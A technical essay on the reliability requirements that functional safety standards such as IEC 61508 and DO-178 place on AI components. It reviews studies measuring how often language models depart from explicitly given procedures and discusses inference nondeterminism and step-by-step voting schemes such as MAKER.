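# Reliability requirements for AI components that must follow a fixed procedure in safety-critical systems

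## What safety standards ask of a component that carries out a procedure

Functional safety is the part of a system's safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs, such as a valve opening when pressure rises or an interlock stopping a press when someone lifts the guard. Engineers used to build these responses with relays and now mostly use programmed logic. Functional safety standards are based on the assumption that someone can write down what the logic must do and check that it does so. Components that developers train on data, instead of programming line by line, fit that assumption badly. Language models are the extreme case because they can read a written procedure and act on it, but nobody can yet guarantee that they will carry it out exactly.

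The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) maintains the general standard, IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (second edition, 2010). Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, calls it probably the most widely accepted generic standard in the field. Civil aviation has its own rules.

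### A five-step rule

A safety function is an action a system must perform to reach or keep a safe state, in which the hazard from the equipment is absent or tolerable. A slide overview of the standard (IEC, 2022) gives an example in which a valve must open within 2 seconds once the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, to keep the vessel from rupturing. Suppose the logic between the sensors and the valve has five steps and runs ten times a second.

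1. Read the pressure from three transmitters.
2. Mark a transmitter as high if it reads 2.6 bar or more, or if it gives no valid reading.
3. Count the marks.
4. If the count is two or more, set the trip. If the count is lower and an operator is turning the reset key, clear the trip. Otherwise leave it as it was.
5. Command the valve open if the trip is set, and closed if it is not.

This is a fixed procedure, meaning a complete written specification of steps with exactly one correct result for each input (counting the stored trip as part of the input). The IEC vocabulary defines "algorithm" in much the same way. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) quotes the definition as a "completely determined finite sequence of instructions".

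Executing the rule exactly means giving that one result, in time, for every combination of readings, including combinations nobody expects. The valve must open for readings of 2.7 bar, 2.5 bar and nothing, because a missing reading counts as high, but it must stay shut for 2.7, 2.5 and 2.5 bar. A component that treated a missing reading as low would give the correct result on nearly every scan in the plant's life, but would leave the valve shut if two transmitters lost power together and the pressure rose.

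"Deterministic", "correct", "predictable" and "reliable" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably to describe good behaviour here. A component is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same input and state, even if that output is wrong. If someone mistypes 2.6 as 6.2 in step 2, the program will leave the valve shut at 5 bar every time. A component is correct if it agrees with the specification on all inputs, but the specification may itself be wrong, and comparing the program with it will not reveal that.

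A component is predictable if engineers can work out from its design what it will do with an input that nobody has tried. They can do this for the mistyped program, but often not for a neural network, a large mathematical function whose numerical weights come from training, even if the weights are frozen and repeated runs give identical outputs. Ladkin adds that researchers have found networks whose decisions depend on the order in which the training data arrived, so the same data and training recipe need not produce the same behaviour.

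Reliability is the probability that a component performs as required under stated conditions for a stated time. It therefore depends on the operational profile, which is the set of inputs the component will receive in use and how often each occurs. For example, a component that misreads a missing signal may be very reliable in a plant with sound power supplies and unreliable in a plant with bad ones, even though its code is the same in both.

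A component can behave randomly and still be safe. Fowler breaks the operation of a pedestrian crossing into 13 steps and adds that pedestrians and vehicles must never have a "go" signal at the same time. The designer must also decide how long a pedestrian waits after pressing the button. A controller that picked the wait at random, for example between 10 and 40 seconds, would not be deterministic. But if every wait in that range is acceptable, and a separate circuit makes simultaneous "go" signals impossible, every output the controller can produce is safe. Strictly speaking, such a controller no longer follows a fixed procedure, because its designer has specified a set of permitted outputs rather than a single correct one.

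Reliability also falls short of safety in a way that Fowler thinks assessors in rail and air traffic management have missed. He writes the risk reduction that a safety function actually delivers as

δR(act) = δR(max) − δR(l) − δR(c)

Here δR(max) is what the function would achieve if it never failed, δR(l) is the part lost when it does not operate, and δR(c) is the new risk from operating at the wrong time or in the wrong way. If a valve always opens correctly but is too small, δR(l) and δR(c) are both zero, but the vessel still bursts. Fowler applies the same reasoning to a British minister's suggestion in 2021 that self-driving would make journeys safer because human error plays some part in 85% of road accidents. That percentage leaves out the accidents that drivers' skill prevents, which an automated driver must also prevent. For AI components, δR(c) probably matters more than it did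 for relays, because a model that goes wrong will usually still produce an output, often a plausible one.

### Random and systematic failure

Random hardware failures occur as parts wear out, for example when a seal leaks or a contact welds shut. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but a manufacturer can measure the failure rate over thousands of identical parts. A systematic failure comes from a fault in design or specification and recurs whenever its conditions recur. The IEC 61508 definition, which Ladkin reproduces, describes it as "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation. Software bugs cause systematic failures. According to a note in IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, the bug exists beforehand and the failure occurs when input data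 activate it.

According to IEC's overview, designers in the 1970s concentrated on random hardware failures, until the growth of complex systems forced them to pay attention to systematic ones. The overview cites a study of 34 control-system incidents by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. The primary cause lay in the specification in 44% of the incidents, in design and implementation in 15%, and in changes after commissioning in 20%. The sample is small, and a count of incidents doesn't give a failure rate. Still, some of the roughly 15 systems in the specification group may have done exactly what their specification said.

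Duplicating a component helps against wear but does little against design faults. If three processors run the program with the mistyped 6.2, they will all give the same output, and the valve will stay shut. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent components fail at once.

A language model that samples its output may give different results on the same input, which blurs the distinction between random and systematic failures. Its errors can look random although nothing has worn out. In practice, the important question is whether the errors are independent. Suppose the per-step error rate, the probability of getting a single step wrong, is one in a thousand. If the errors are independent, the model gets all the steps of a five-step procedure right with probability 0.999⁵, or about 0.995. Roughly one run in 200 goes wrong, which at ten runs a second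 makes about 180 wrong results an hour.

When pressure really rises, the logic might have ten scans to open the valve in time. If errors are independent, the chance of ten in a row is around 10⁻²³. But if something in the readings causes the error, it is present in all ten scans, and they may well all fail. Errors in the other direction do less harm, but because the trip latches, one false count of two is enough to open the valve and stop the plant.

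### The numbers, and what software has to show instead

IEC 61508 grades safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) according to the risk. In an example from IEC's overview, a hazard would kill one person about every 10 years without protection. A safety function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 would lower the rate to one death about every 800 years.

For functions that act only on demand, and no more than once a year, the measure is the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the function fails when needed. The risk reduction factor is the inverse of the PFD. A factor of 80 requires a PFD of 0.0125, which is SIL 1. The overview sets a factor of 150 for the pressure-vessel function, so its PFD must be no higher than about 0.0067, which is SIL 2. Functions that act more often, or continuously, have a limit on dangerous failures per hour instead.

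| SIL | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | High demand or continuous: average frequency of dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | ≥ 10⁻⁵ to < 10⁻⁴ | > 10,000 to ≤ 100,000 | ≥ 10⁻⁹ to < 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | ≥ 10⁻⁴ to < 10⁻³ | > 1,000 to ≤ 10,000 | ≥ 10⁻⁸ to < 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | ≥ 10⁻³ to < 10⁻² | > 100 to ≤ 1,000 | ≥ 10⁻⁷ to < 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | ≥ 10⁻² to < 10⁻¹ | > 10 to ≤ 100 | ≥ 10⁻⁶ to < 10⁻⁵ |

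These bands are from the 2010 edition; IEC (2025) has a revised part on definitions in draft. The bottom of the SIL 4 band is also a limit on what anyone may claim for a single safety-related system, which IEC explains as the best that relatively complex systems can currently achieve. A SIL applies to a safety function, not a component, so calling an AI model "SIL 2" is meaningless unless the function is named. As Fowler points out from the standard's own notes, "SIL 3 controller" properly means a controller that can support functions up to SIL 3.

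For hardware, engineers can combine measured failure rates and compare the total with the table. They can't do this for software. IEC concedes that nobody can, in general, quantify the probability of systematic failures, but it lets developers claim that a function achieves its target if they have met all the requirements in the standard. Those requirements cover how people specify, write, review and test the program, and they grow stricter with the SIL. "You don't quantify the performance of code," a practitioner says in Operations Engineer's *Safety all the way through*; his trade relies on audits and on measures to avoid errors. The figure attached to the software in a SIL 3 function is therefore a convention based on industrial experience and judgement, not on measurement of that particular program. Engineers could try to infer a failure rate from large numbers of tests, but Ladkin describes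 statistical evaluation of safety software as controversial.

Aviation has a similar division. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which gives guidance for large aeroplanes, ties the allowable probability of a failure condition to its severity. DO-178, the industry's guideline for airborne software, has five software levels that normally correspond to the same severities.

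| Failure condition | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour, on the order of | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually loss of the aeroplane | 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins | 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slight reduction in safety margins | 10⁻³ or less | D |
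| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |

The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the one-in-a-billion figure by taking an objective of less than one accident in 10 million hours for all systems together and dividing it among an assumed 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to accumulate a billion hours. A system that meets the figure must also have no single failure with a catastrophic result, and the FAA counts any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent as a single failure.

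Level A describes how much work the developers did to assure a program, not a failure rate such as one per billion hours. For instance, they must test that each condition in each decision can by itself change the outcome, whereas at Level C the tests need only execute every statement. The FAA's definitions also separate failure rates from development work by calling a mistake in requirements or design an "error", which may cause failures but is not itself a failure. Exhaustive testing can find such errors in simple systems. The FAA accepts that complex systems have too many states to test, or that nobody can determine them all, so it relies on development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors. This work must be more rigorous when the consequences would be worse.

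This works for ordinary code because a reviewer can trace a requirement to the part of the program that implements it. Step 2 of the valve rule has a line that tests for a missing reading and a test that exercises that line, but a neural network's weights contain no such line to check. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, points out that high accuracy does not satisfy certifiers, who also want each function traced to a requirement and evidence of what happens with invalid inputs and degraded sensors. Ladkin says the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle "black box" software, whose internal workings resist analysis. He does not include older, symbolic AI, which manipulates explicit logical rules and is mostly open to the usual verification methods.

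### Listing the ways to fail

A failure mode is a way a component can depart from its specification. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts go through a design part by part and record what each failure mode would do to the system, how someone would notice it, and what should happen then. One row for the pressure vessel might read as follows.

| Failure mode | Effect | Detection | Safe reaction |
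|---|---|---|---|
| Transmitter 2 freezes at 1.8 bar | It never counts as high, so the trip needs both of the other transmitters | The logic compares the three readings and flags one that differs from the other two by 0.3 bar for 5 seconds | Treat transmitter 2 as giving no valid reading; step 2 then marks it high, and one further mark opens the valve |

If the vessel normally sits at 1.8 bar, the comparison in the row won't detect the failure until the pressure changes. Until then the failure is latent, the FAA's term for one that nobody detects when it occurs. The safe reaction also has a drawback, because with transmitter 2 marked high, a single false reading elsewhere will open the valve unnecessarily. Schneider Electric's *Functional Safety Terminology* reproduces the IEC 61508 definition, which counts this as a safe failure because the spurious action puts the equipment into a safe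 state.

The rest of the row depends on the first cell, because an analyst who hasn't identified the failure mode can't design a way to detect it or prepare a reaction. A language model that receives the five steps as text might skip the count, reuse a reading from the previous scan, act on a sentence in a maintenance note, or answer with a question. An analyst can keep adding rows without ever knowing whether the list is complete. IEC gave much the same reason for not building the standard around fail-safe design, which is most useful when failure modes are well defined and complexity is fairly low. The 2010 edition does accept fail-safe principles where a design meets the relevant clauses.

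Part of the analysis is still possible. If the model's only connection to the plant is a signal with two values, it can fail at that boundary in just four ways: open when it should be closed, closed when it should be open, late, or silent. An analyst can list these failures without knowing how the model works inside. Restricting the output this way therefore lets the analyst fill in the effect column and, with some independent measurement of pressure, the detection column too. The analyst still wouldn't know which conditions cause each failure, how often each would occur, or whether several channels would fail together.

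### Where the component sits

An AI component for the vessel could have any of five roles. It could carry out the safety function itself, reading the transmitters and commanding the valve. It could advise a person, who watches a display and presses the button. It could act under a run-time monitor, a simpler and separately verified component that tests its outputs during operation and overrides them where necessary. It could run outside the safety function, adjusting the feed rate to save energy while the unchanged five-step logic continues to protect the vessel. Or engineers could use it only during development, to draft the logic or propose tests, without installing it in the plant.

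The AI component's position in the system determines what the safety case must prove. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If the AI component makes the decisions, the evidence about that component must be enough to show that the whole safety target is met. In the early 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 with a neural network that altered the control commands, but much of the protection came from having a pilot aboard and flying over nearly empty desert.

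The standard can still apply to a component when a person acts on its output. IEC's list of typical safety-related systems includes decision-support tools "where erroneous results affect safety". The FAA considers it infeasible at present to assign probabilities to crew errors, and it gives credit for a crew's action only if the crew will recognise the indication and can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time.

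A run-time monitor takes on most of the safety burden, which helps when checking a decision is easier than making it. Preventing simultaneous "go" signals to conflicting traffic at a crossing takes far less logic than timing the traffic. A monitor is often less useful for a fixed procedure, because to tell whether each valve command was correct it would have to run the five steps itself, and then the AI component would add nothing. The monitor also has to stay connected. Ladkin recalls the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Its software kept changing its classification of her in the last five seconds, and the car maker's automatic braking, which might have served as a check, had been switched off in favour of Uber's system.

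A component outside the safety function can still undermine it by triggering it too often. With a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 1 in 150 and one demand every 10 years, the valve fails to protect the vessel about once in 1,500 years. If an energy optimiser triggers the valve every week by pushing the pressure to 2.6 bar, the same valve fails about once in three years, and the function no longer counts as low demand. Using a model only during development avoids that risk because the model is absent when the plant runs, but any mistake it leaves in the code becomes a systematic fault. People can, however, review and test the fixed code before anything depends on it.

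## Language models given an explicit procedure

Using a language model to carry out a safety function directly requires knowing how often it will depart from the written steps. Most tests of language models don't measure this, because a model that fails a maths problem may have chosen the wrong method or made a mistake while following the right one. Four groups of researchers ruled out the first possibility by putting the whole procedure in the prompt. They used toy tasks (moving disks between pegs, adding numbers, following a table of rules, and chained arithmetic), but a short program can check the results, as it can for the valve rule.

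A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a setting called temperature controls how the software picks one. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures, it picks at random, favouring more probable tokens. Reasoning models, also called thinking models, write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer.

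### Tower of Hanoi with the solution attached

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on this and three other puzzles. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times, and a simulator failed the whole answer if any move was illegal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time but almost never succeeded with eight or more disks.

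The researchers then added the standard algorithm to the prompt: to move n disks, move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk to the target, then move the n − 1 disks on top of it. They expected this to help, since following a method should take less computation than finding one. Accuracy did not improve and still collapsed at roughly the same number of disks. They got the same result with Checker Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of counters along a line.

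The Hanoi result is stronger than the Checker Jumping result. The Checker Jumping "algorithm" is hardly a fixed procedure. It is a search that tries moves and backs out of dead ends, and it relies on a move-checking routine that the prompt only outlined. With four counters a side, the search takes far more operations than the 24 moves that solve the puzzle. The Hanoi algorithm does determine every move, but the prompt presented it only as something the model "can use", and the simulator accepted any legal route to the goal. A model could therefore ignore the procedure and still pass.

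The best-known objection concerns the length of the answers. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by the model Claude Opus according to its acknowledgements, Lawsen (2025) quotes an output that broke off with "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Lawsen estimates that a move takes about 10 tokens, so Apple's limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks. On these figures, the limit can't explain failures at eight or nine disks, which Lawsen attributes to the models stopping well before they have to. When Lawsen asked four models for a program that prints the 15-disk solution, they were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though the trials were too few for firm statistics.

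Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move comes early, typically around move 40 or 50 of the 255 for eight disks and within the first 100 or so for ten. This seems a good, though limited, answer, because a list that stops for lack of room should be correct up to that point, and these lists contain mistakes. Shojaee and colleagues did accept Lawsen's separate objection that some of their river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and they dropped the larger puzzles, but this does not affect the Hanoi test.

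Who is right matters less for a safety function. If a model stops partway through its commands because the answer is getting long, it has not carried out the procedure, and the valve gets no signal. Lawsen's distinction between being unable to list the moves and declining to list them matters for claims about reasoning. The successful programs are more relevant to engineers, because a plant could run the program instead of the model.

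Apple also tested whether random sampling caused the failures by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero. The model failed at eight disks, where ordinary sampling had succeeded 18.2% of the time. The comparison is weak because each size has only one starting position, so repeated runs at temperature zero provide little more information than a single run. Still, the failure looks systematic, meaning that the eight-disk prompt triggers it and sending the same prompt again won't help.

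### Running sums, and errors that breed errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) think that the models Apple tested knew the plan, since they began correctly, but failed to execute it. They designed an easier task, in which the prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the user names one or more words, and the model must add their values to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after those two words is 57. Adding "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) then brings it to −39.

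In the first test, seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, received one word per turn and had to answer without writing out any working. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. By turn 15, however, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half its runs.

When the researchers tested each operation separately, the models looked up values and added pairs of numbers almost perfectly. They made errors when they had to keep a total while looking up values. An engineer who tested only the separate operations would have passed models that could not carry out the full procedure for 15 turns.

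The models also became less accurate on individual turns as a run went on. The researchers scored each turn against the total the model had last given, so an early mistake did not make every later turn count as wrong. As the run continued, the text grew longer, which is known to reduce accuracy, but it also accumulated wrong answers. To separate the two causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen fraction of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

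The smaller models fell below their starting accuracy even with an entirely correct history, so length alone does some harm. Their accuracy fell further as the researchers planted more errors. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were close to perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but their accuracy also fell as the planted errors increased. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They attribute it to training, which rewards a model for producing a likely continuation of its text, and after a page of wrong totals another wrong total is likely.

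Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The software deletes their reasoning between turns, and the researchers found that this reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Prompting a model to recheck its last total did not fix the problem, and the model sometimes made a mistake in the recheck. The researchers also read logs of failed runs on three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that something similar had happened in 20% to 48% of the failures, though they acknowledge that such judgements are subjective.

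The valve rule contains a small loop of the same kind, because the next scan reads the stored trip, which is an earlier output. Clearing the history after each scan would remove most of the opportunity for self-conditioning, but the system has to keep the stored trip.

The study's most quoted figures come from another test, in which the model gets all the words at once and may write out its working. The test measured the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time, a stricter threshold than the 50% usually used elsewhere in the paper. The longest list was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Larger non-thinking models that had to answer directly could not get beyond six words.

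These figures are rough because the researchers ran the commercial models only 20 to 50 times to save money. Addition gives the same total in any order, so the test doesn't show that a model went through the list in sequence, which the valve rule requires. The researchers therefore added a version with chains of 2×2 matrices, where the order matters. Without working, the models failed to multiply even two matrices, but working helped a great deal, as it had with addition.

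### Tables of rules and chains of arithmetic

The structure of a procedure can matter as much as its length. Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning*, gave models a finite-state machine, a list of states with rules for moving between them. One rule might be "from *cat*, on action *red*, go to *desk*". The words are arbitrary, so a model can't guess the next state from their meaning.

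Samiei and colleagues compared two machines with 80 rules each, one with 2 states and 40 actions and the other with 40 states and 2 actions. After 50 steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash had made no errors in any of its runs on the 40-state machine, but it had a perfect record in only about half its runs on the 2-state machine. Qwen3-235B also did better with 40 states, even though a blind guess between two states is right half the time. Samiei and colleagues suggest that the models have difficulty finding the right rule, since with 2 states they have to choose among 40 nearly identical lines that begin with the same state.

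If they are right, this is a problem for interlocks, which tend to have few states and many combinations of inputs. The vessel's trip is either set or clear, and everything else depends on three transmitters and a key. But the five-step rule reduces those combinations to a count, so a model reading it would not have to search a table. A cause-and-effect chart that lists every combination on its own line would be closer to the harder machine.

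In a smaller machine with 4 states and 5 actions, accuracy collapsed when the researchers gave the model two actions per turn instead of one. Accuracy largely recovered when they let it write down the intermediate state.

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest and most recent of the four studies. It tests 15 open models, from 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, on 55,000 arithmetic procedures at temperature zero. A five-step procedure might add two inputs, subtract the second input, divide by the second input, multiply by the result of step 1 and subtract the result of step 2. With inputs of 6 and 3, the steps give 9, 6, 2, 18 and the final answer, 12.

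The average share of correct first answers fell from 63% for 5-step procedures to 20% for 95-step procedures. The share of outputs with any readable answer fell by about 25 percentage points over the same range. Missing or unreadable answers can therefore account for at most about 25 of the 43 points lost, and the rest must be wrong answers. This distinction is useful to a designer because a simple timer can detect a missing command but not a wrong one. Many outputs also showed fewer steps than the procedure contained. Models almost never gave the right answer after first giving a wrong one.

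Accuracy fell further when a step needed values from several steps back, dropping about 24 points on average as the look-back increased from one step to seven. Tasks with long look-backs probably resemble real control logic more closely than running totals do, since interlocks often refer to conditions set much earlier.

The 20% is not a reliable estimate for control logic, because the test required difficult arithmetic and the valve rule only compares and counts. Panda and colleagues found that models scored about 35 points lower on multiplication and division than on addition and subtraction. Some products exceeded 10¹⁹⁰, some divisors were close to zero, and an answer had to match to three decimal places, so a model could take every step in the right order and still fail through rounding. However, the decline with length appeared across input ranges and for both whole numbers and decimals.

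### From one step to a whole procedure

Suppose that a component gets each step wrong with probability p_err, that this probability stays the same throughout, that errors are independent, and that the component never corrects one. It gets the first step right with probability 1 − p_err, the first two right with probability (1 − p_err)², and all t steps right with probability

success = (1 − p_err)ᵗ

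Taking logarithms gives the longest procedure that the component completes with a required probability s:

t = ln(s) / ln(1 − p_err) ≈ −ln(s) / p_err

Sinha and colleagues derive the same relation and find it hopeful, because halving an already small error rate doubles the length of task a model can finish. But the required success rate, s, has just as strong an effect. The numerator is 0.693 for s = 0.5 and 0.001 for s = 0.999, so requiring 99.9% success instead of 50% cuts the length by a factor of about 693.

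A hypothetical component that completes 2,100 steps half the time has a p_err of 0.693/2,100, or about 0.00033. It can complete about 3 steps with 99.9% reliability, and it fails a 20-step procedure about 0.66% of the time. GPT-5 did better, completing 2,176 steps 80% of the time. The table applies the formula to the hypothetical component and the four commercial models.

| Component | Implied p_err | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed at 99.9% | Chance of failing a 20-step procedure |
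|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical, 2,100 steps at 50% | 0.00033 | 2,100 | 3 | 0.66% |
| GPT-5, 2,176 steps at 80% | 0.00010 | about 6,800 | 9 | 0.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, 432 steps at 80% | 0.00052 | about 1,340 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Grok 4, 384 steps at 80% | 0.00058 | about 1,190 | 1 | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 120 steps at 80% | 0.0019 | about 370 | 0 | 3.7% |

A failure rate of 0.66% (0.0066) falls within the SIL 2 band for probability of failure on demand. This is not enough to qualify the component for SIL 2, because the transmitters and the valve share that allowance with the logic, and the IEC 61508 requirements for software concern how it is developed, not a test score. The test also used sums of five-letter words, which do not match the operational profile of a pressure vessel. Real demands occur when the plant is behaving abnormally, perhaps with two transmitters failed and a third drifting.

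There is also too little data. If GPT-5 had added up 16 lists out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 56% to 94%. Its implied chance of failing a 20-step procedure would then be between 0.05% and 0.5%, a range that covers parts of two SIL bands. An engineer needs about 300 runs of the actual procedure without a failure, on inputs that represent real demands, to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100, and about 3,000 to claim that it is below one in 1,000.

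The assumption that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate is doubtful. Self-conditioning means that one error raises the chance of another. In Apple's experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got past 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. If the error rate were constant, the number of disks should not affect where the first mistake falls, although with 25 samples per size, some of the difference may be chance. The two finite-state machines had the same number of rules, but the implied error rate was about 1.4% per step for one and close to zero for the other.

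The average results from Panda and colleagues show how inaccurate the formula can be. A 20% success rate at 95 steps implies an error rate of 1.7% per step, from which the formula predicts 92% success at 5 steps. The measured rate was 63%. An average over many models and many kinds of arithmetic includes some cases that fail almost at once and others that hardly ever fail, and the successes at 95 steps come mostly from the easy ones. An error rate calculated from long runs can therefore make short procedures look much safer than they are. The calculation for GPT-5 also extrapolates from long runs to short ones, from 2,176 steps down to 20. If GPT-5's errors became more frequent towards the end of a long list, the calculation would be too pessimistic, and the published figures don't show which effect is larger.

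METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do unaided, uses a similar idea with time in place of steps. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which would be about a third of the 50% horizon if the formula held. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour would then have an 80% horizon of about 19 minutes and a 99.9% horizon of about 5 seconds. Tasks that take people equally long differ in how hard they are for a model, so success falls more gradually with length than the formula predicts, and the true 80% horizon is likely to be less than a third of the 50% horizon.

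Models are improving quickly, and none of the four experiments covers the commercial models of late 2026. If the formula is right, raising the success rate on a task of fixed length from 50% to 99.9% takes between nine and ten doublings of the horizon. Sinha and colleagues cite a doubling time of seven months from METR's 2025 data, while *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives 89 days for the period since 2024. At those rates, the improvement would take about 2.3 to 5.5 years, but this estimate rests on an assumption that has just been shown to be shaky. A newer model might well complete all these toy procedures, but it would still have to be tested in the 3,000 trials.

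The experiments also test only whether a model does the steps, not whether it does anything else. A model with access to other equipment could get every step right and still issue a command that isn't in the procedure.

### Different outputs from the same prompt

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, a setting that should make it deterministic. These differences start with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

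Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that a language model's output can vary for the same input mainly because servers process many users' requests together, in batches. To keep the processor busy, the software divides up the additions differently for large and small batches. This changes the order of the additions, so the number of other people using the service affects the last digits of one person's calculation. Many engineers instead blame the graphics processors, on the theory that thousands of calculations finish in an unpredictable order. But the same matrix multiplication on the same data, repeated 1,000 times on one processor, gives identical results down to the last bit.

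Usually this has no visible effect. But when the two most probable tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can swap them, and the rest of the output builds on the new token. According to *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, a commentary on that work, Thinking Machines sent the same request 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different outputs. The outputs were the same for the first 102 tokens and then diverged.

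The number and version of processors can have the same effect as batch size. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found this even when the software always took the most probable token. Reasoning models were particularly sensitive, because a rounding difference early in the working can lead to a different line of reasoning. This is a problem because models needed such working to carry out long procedures in the running-sum test.

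To restore determinism, Thinking Machines recommends software that performs the additions in the same order whatever the batch size, although this makes the model somewhat slower. A plant could also run its own copy of a model on fixed hardware, one request at a time. Either method would make the answers repeatable, though not necessarily correct.

Repeatability would also last only while the hardware and software stay the same. Thinking Machines notes that a different processor or software version may give different values, even when each gives repeatable results on its own. Replacing a failed graphics card with a newer one could therefore change the model's response to an input it handled correctly in testing. An engineer would have to treat the replacement as a change to the safety logic and rerun the tests.

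## Making a language model follow the steps by decomposition, voting and outside control

A language model that gets one step in a thousand wrong will almost certainly fail a procedure of several thousand steps, unless something outside the model catches the errors. Two recent systems surround the model with ordinary code to catch them. Both split the procedure into single steps, which the code gives to the model one at a time. MAKER adds a vote on every step, while a system from Amazon Web Services records what the model reports at each step.

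### A vote on every step

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used MAKER to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. The system made all 1,048,575 required moves correctly using gpt-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model.

At each step, the code sends the model a prompt containing the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a two-line procedure. The procedure is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it alone. The model replies with one move and the resulting position. Every call starts with an empty history, so the prompt doesn't contain a record of the model's earlier mistakes. In the running-sum tests, such a record made later mistakes more likely.

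The code sends the same prompt repeatedly until one answer has k more votes than any other. It discards any answer longer than 750 tokens and any answer in the wrong format, including a position that doesn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that long or malformed answers often followed reasoning that had gone wrong. In one sample, the model treated a disk underneath another as movable, identified three "only legal" moves, and repeated itself until it ran out of tokens.

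Let p be the probability that a single vote is right, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong votes go to the same rival answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If every vote in it went the other way, the wrong answer would win instead. The original sequence contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is more probable than its mirror image by a factor of (p/(1 − p))ᵏ, however long it is. That factor gives the odds that the right answer wins, which makes the probability

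P(step right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The chance of an error-free run is this number raised to the power of the number of steps. The results for p = 0.99 and 1,048,575 steps are as follows.

| Lead required, k | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance of an error-free run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | effectively 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | effectively 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
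| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

If the model gets each step right 99% of the time, each extra vote in the required lead, k, divides the error rate by 99, so the k needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With k = 4, the run would need a little over four million calls. The model was in fact more than 99% accurate, with an error rate of around one in a thousand on its shorter answers, and Meyerson and colleagues chose k = 3.

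Voting works this well only because the pieces are small. At a 1% error rate per move, a model that writes out 1,000 moves in a single answer gets them all right about once in 23,000 attempts. Two such answers would almost never match, so a vote could not select one.

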